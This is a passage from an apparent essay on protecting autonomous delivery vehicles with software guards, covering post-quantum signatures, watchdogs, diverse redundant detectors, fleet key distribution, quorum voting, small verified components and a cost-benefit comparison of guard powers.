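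If the signature check is in software, the maker can add a post-quantum algorithm through an update signed with the old one. The maker has to do this while the old signatures are still trustworthy, and the vehicle must then stop accepting them, or a forger will keep using the old algorithm. The new signatures are much longer, typically a few thousand bytes compared with 64 for a common older type. The NSA therefore recommends leaving spare memory and processing power for later algorithms, and planning to replace hardware where necessary.

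*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. For an operator about to order a hundred vehicles, the most useful step is to ask the supplier, before signing the contract, whether the root of trust can verify post-quantum signatures.

### Watchdogs and guards of different designs

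A watchdog is a simple independent circuit that acts when an expected signal stops. If the guard signals once a second and the watchdog tolerates two missed signals, the vehicle begins to slow about 3 seconds after an intruder switches the guard off. At full speed, it travels 30 metres in that time. But the signal shows only that something is still sending it. An intruder who controls the guard can keep the signal going, and a detector with a sabotaged threshold sends it as usual.

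A stronger test feeds the guard a recorded attack from time to time, through its own input rather than over the bus, and checks that it raises an alarm. If the tests come at random, every 10 minutes on average, a silenced detector has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for half an hour. Such testing is too slow to stop an attack that takes seconds, but it would expose a guard that someone silenced days in advance. The test works only if the guard cannot distinguish the recorded attack from real traffic. If there are only a few recordings, an intruder could program the guard to raise an alarm for those and nothing else.

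Several guards are harder to subvert than one if they differ. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of subverting each of three guards, and the vehicle follows the majority. If the three chances are independent, the intruder has a 0.03% chance of controlling at least two. If there is also a 0.5% chance that all three share an exploitable flaw, the intruder's chance rises to about 0.53%. Nearly all of that comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth copy of the same guard would barely help.

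In Help Net Security, Horowitz called the Secure Sentinel "far more secure than the system it monitors". He proposes using different hardware, operating systems and programming languages to avoid shared flaws. Cheap hardware makes this affordable. The Sentinel also changes its configuration over time, presumably so that attackers can't rely on what they learned about it earlier.

Differences in hardware and language don't help if every guard uses the same false sensor reading, or if separate teams have worked from the same mistaken specification. The vehicle also needs something to count the guards' votes. In Horowitz's design, dedicated processing does this, and an intruder who controlled it could ignore all three guards.

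### When a neighbouring guard is compromised

Guards in a fleet can warn one another, which gives an attacker another way to mislead them. Kott and colleagues describe two kinds of attack in an appendix on security and trust. In a Sybil attack, an adversary adds fake agents to the network to influence its joint decisions. An adversary can also take over a genuine agent and use it to send misleading observations or to share information that leaves the others more exposed.

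Secret keys installed before service keep fakes out, but it matters how the operator distributes them. If all vehicles share one key, a single stolen vehicle exposes the fleet. For small devices, Kott and colleagues mention a scheme in which each device receives m keys drawn at random from a pool of S, and two devices can communicate directly if they have a key in common. The probability of this is:

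P = 1 − C(S − m, m) / C(S, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With a pool of 10,000 keys and 83 keys per device, P is about 50%. An adversary who captures one device gets 0.83% of the pool, and so has a 0.83% chance of holding the key that any two other devices use. After ten captures, the chance is about 8%. The computers on the delivery vehicles are powerful enough for each to have its own key pair, so the operator has no reason to accept that risk.

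Keys do not solve the problem of an adversary taking over a genuine guard. Blue-17 suspected Blue-23 because of an invalid signature, but a more careful intruder would leave the signing program in place and use it. Kott and colleagues suggest keeping signing keys in protected hardware. This stops an intruder from copying the key, but one who controls an authorised program can still have the hardware sign a false warning. A neighbour compromised in this way is the most dangerous kind because its messages pass every cryptographic check.

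For this reason, Kott and colleagues also consider trust based on behaviour, in which agents observe one another and each earns a reputation score. But an adversary can behave well until its score is high, and an honest vehicle that reports something unusual may lose its good score. Kott and colleagues also want the command centre to compare reports from different sources. If one delivery vehicle reports forged satellite signals at a junction, the control centre can check whether two others that passed at the same time noticed anything. Comparing reports is probably the better method for a fleet that is usually in contact with its control centre.

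Some proposed agents can also act on their neighbours. A compromised guard could overwrite healthy ones through the mechanism that Blue-17 used to replace Blue-23. *Features and Operation* also worries that copies might spread beyond their intended network, as the Morris worm and Stuxnet did. It suggests that a copy should delete itself outside that network, and that several devices should have to approve each transfer. Suppose n devices vote, f of them are compromised, and a transfer needs q approvals. The rule works if:

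f < q ≤ n − f

The left side stops the compromised devices from approving a transfer by themselves, and the right side lets the honest ones approve a transfer without them. With seven vehicles and four required approvals, the rule tolerates three compromised vehicles. If four are compromised, no value of q satisfies both sides. Fake agents would increase f, so voting also depends on keys that an adversary can't forge. If all seven vehicles have the same exploitable flaw, one attack can compromise them all.

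For the delivery fleet, it would be simpler and safer to let vehicles warn one another but never change one another's software. A warning might make a neighbour slow down or lower its alarm threshold for ten minutes. A false warning would waste some time, and an intruder who sent enough of them could keep the fleet slow.

### Who guards the guard

Nearly every defence above adds a component that watches or restrains the guard, and an intruder might subvert that component too. If attackers can subvert every component, and every component they can subvert needs another to watch it, the chain of watchers never ends and no real machine is secure.

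Engineers usually try to end the chain of guards with a component small enough to check completely. Suppose exploitable flaws occur independently, about once in 10,000 lines of code. A 500-line program then has about a 5% chance of containing any, while a system of 500,000 lines would have about 50. Engineers may also be able to prove mathematically that the small program meets its specification. Horowitz makes a similar case for the Sentinel's small monitoring programs, which need neither high performance nor tight synchronisation and are not intertwined in complex ways.

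A learned detector does not fit this description, since nobody can check by inspection what tens of thousands of parameters will do with every possible input. But the small component can instead be the watchdog, the code that checks signatures, or the rule in the brake controller that limits the guard to gentle braking. Engineers then do not have to trust the detector with the vehicle's safety, because the verified part limits what it can do. They may be able to prove that the guard cannot brake harder than 2 m/s², but not that it will detect an attack.

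Critics can reply that this only moves the need for trust elsewhere. A proof about a program depends on the processor working as documented, which a flaw in the chip or a disturbance in its power supply can prevent. The proof also shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification omits the level crossing, a verified watchdog could stop the vehicle on the rails. The people who made the chip, compiled the program and installed the keys must also be trusted. Horowitz lists insider and supply-chain attacks among the reasons why defending a network and its perimeter is not enough, and they also threaten a small component.

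The reply is correct, but moving trust can still be worthwhile if the new place is harder for an intruder to reach. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the guard's message-reading code might attack a hundred vehicles over the cellular network in an afternoon. To alter a chip, an intruder would have to get into the supply chain or open up each vehicle. The drawback is that if every vehicle has the same chip, one mistake in it affects the whole fleet, and the operator may be unable to repair it. The December announcement raises the same worry about the mathematics that many such chips share.

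The chain can also form a loop, in which the guard monitors the driving computer, the control centre monitors the guard, and the guard checks the signature and plausibility of every order from the control centre. Any of the three could be subverted, but an intruder would have to subvert at least two before the third reacted. This works only if the three have different weaknesses, and it fails when a jammer cuts the link to the control centre. The delivery vehicle could use both ideas, with a small verified component for the seconds when nobody can help and the control centre for longer problems.

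### When a guard raises total risk

Kott describes a defensive agent as "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". The software is complex, so much can go wrong, and its purpose is to change things on the machine. Like the NATO group, Kott would have users weigh the harm it might do against the losses if it does nothing, but admits that this answer is not fully comforting and attaches no numbers to it. A rough version of the comparison is:

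net benefit = damage prevented − cost of false alarms − P(subversion) × damage from subversion

Suppose an attack on the delivery fleet does $100,000 of damage without a guard, as in the earlier ten-second example. The fleet has a hundred vehicles that each work 250 days a year. Each guard meets the target of one false alarm in 30 working days, so the fleet has about 833 false alarms a year. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over the guards, regardless of what the guards are allowed to do.

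A guard that only reports might prevent 20% of the damage from attacks, cost $5 in analyst time per false alarm, and do $50,000 of harm if an intruder took it over. A guard that can brake gently, one vehicle at a time, might prevent 50%, cost $20 per false alarm, and do $500,000 of harm. A guard that can stop the whole fleet at once might prevent 60%, also cost $20 per false alarm, and do $5 million of harm. The table gives the yearly net benefit at three attack frequencies. The highest frequency is the one assumed earlier, one attack per vehicle in 1,000 working days.

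| Guard's powers | One attack in ten years | One attack a year | 25 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | −$2,700 | $15,300 | $495,300 |
| Brakes gently, one vehicle at a time | −$16,700 | $28,300 | $1,228,300 |
| Can stop the whole fleet | −$60,700 | −$6,700 | $1,433,300 |

If attacks are very rare, every guard costs more than it saves, and the operator should spend the money on prevention. At one attack a year, a guard with limited powers is worth having, but one that can stop the fleet costs more than it saves. At 25 attacks a year, the most powerful guard is the best choice. That result is fragile, because attackers who target the fleet so often probably target its guard too. If the chance of subversion rose above about 5.6%, the gently braking guard would again be the better choice.

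The figures are invented, and nobody has good data on how often attackers break into vehicles or their guards. The comparison still shows that a guard is more likely to raise total risk if it has powers that no other computer on the vehicle has, if one flaw would let an intruder take over all the guards at once, or if it gives attackers a new way in. For example, a guard with its own modem can report when the driving computer is compromised, but attackers can also target the modem. Horowitz's design includes a separate link that carries only security commands at a low data rate, which probably gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a second cellular connection would.

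An operator that does not know its attack rate could begin with a guard that only monitors and reports, and allow it to brake after a year or so of records. Those records would give a fairly good estimate of the false alarm rate. They would be much less useful for estimating the attack rate, because if the guard detected no attacks that year, there may have been none or it may have missed them.
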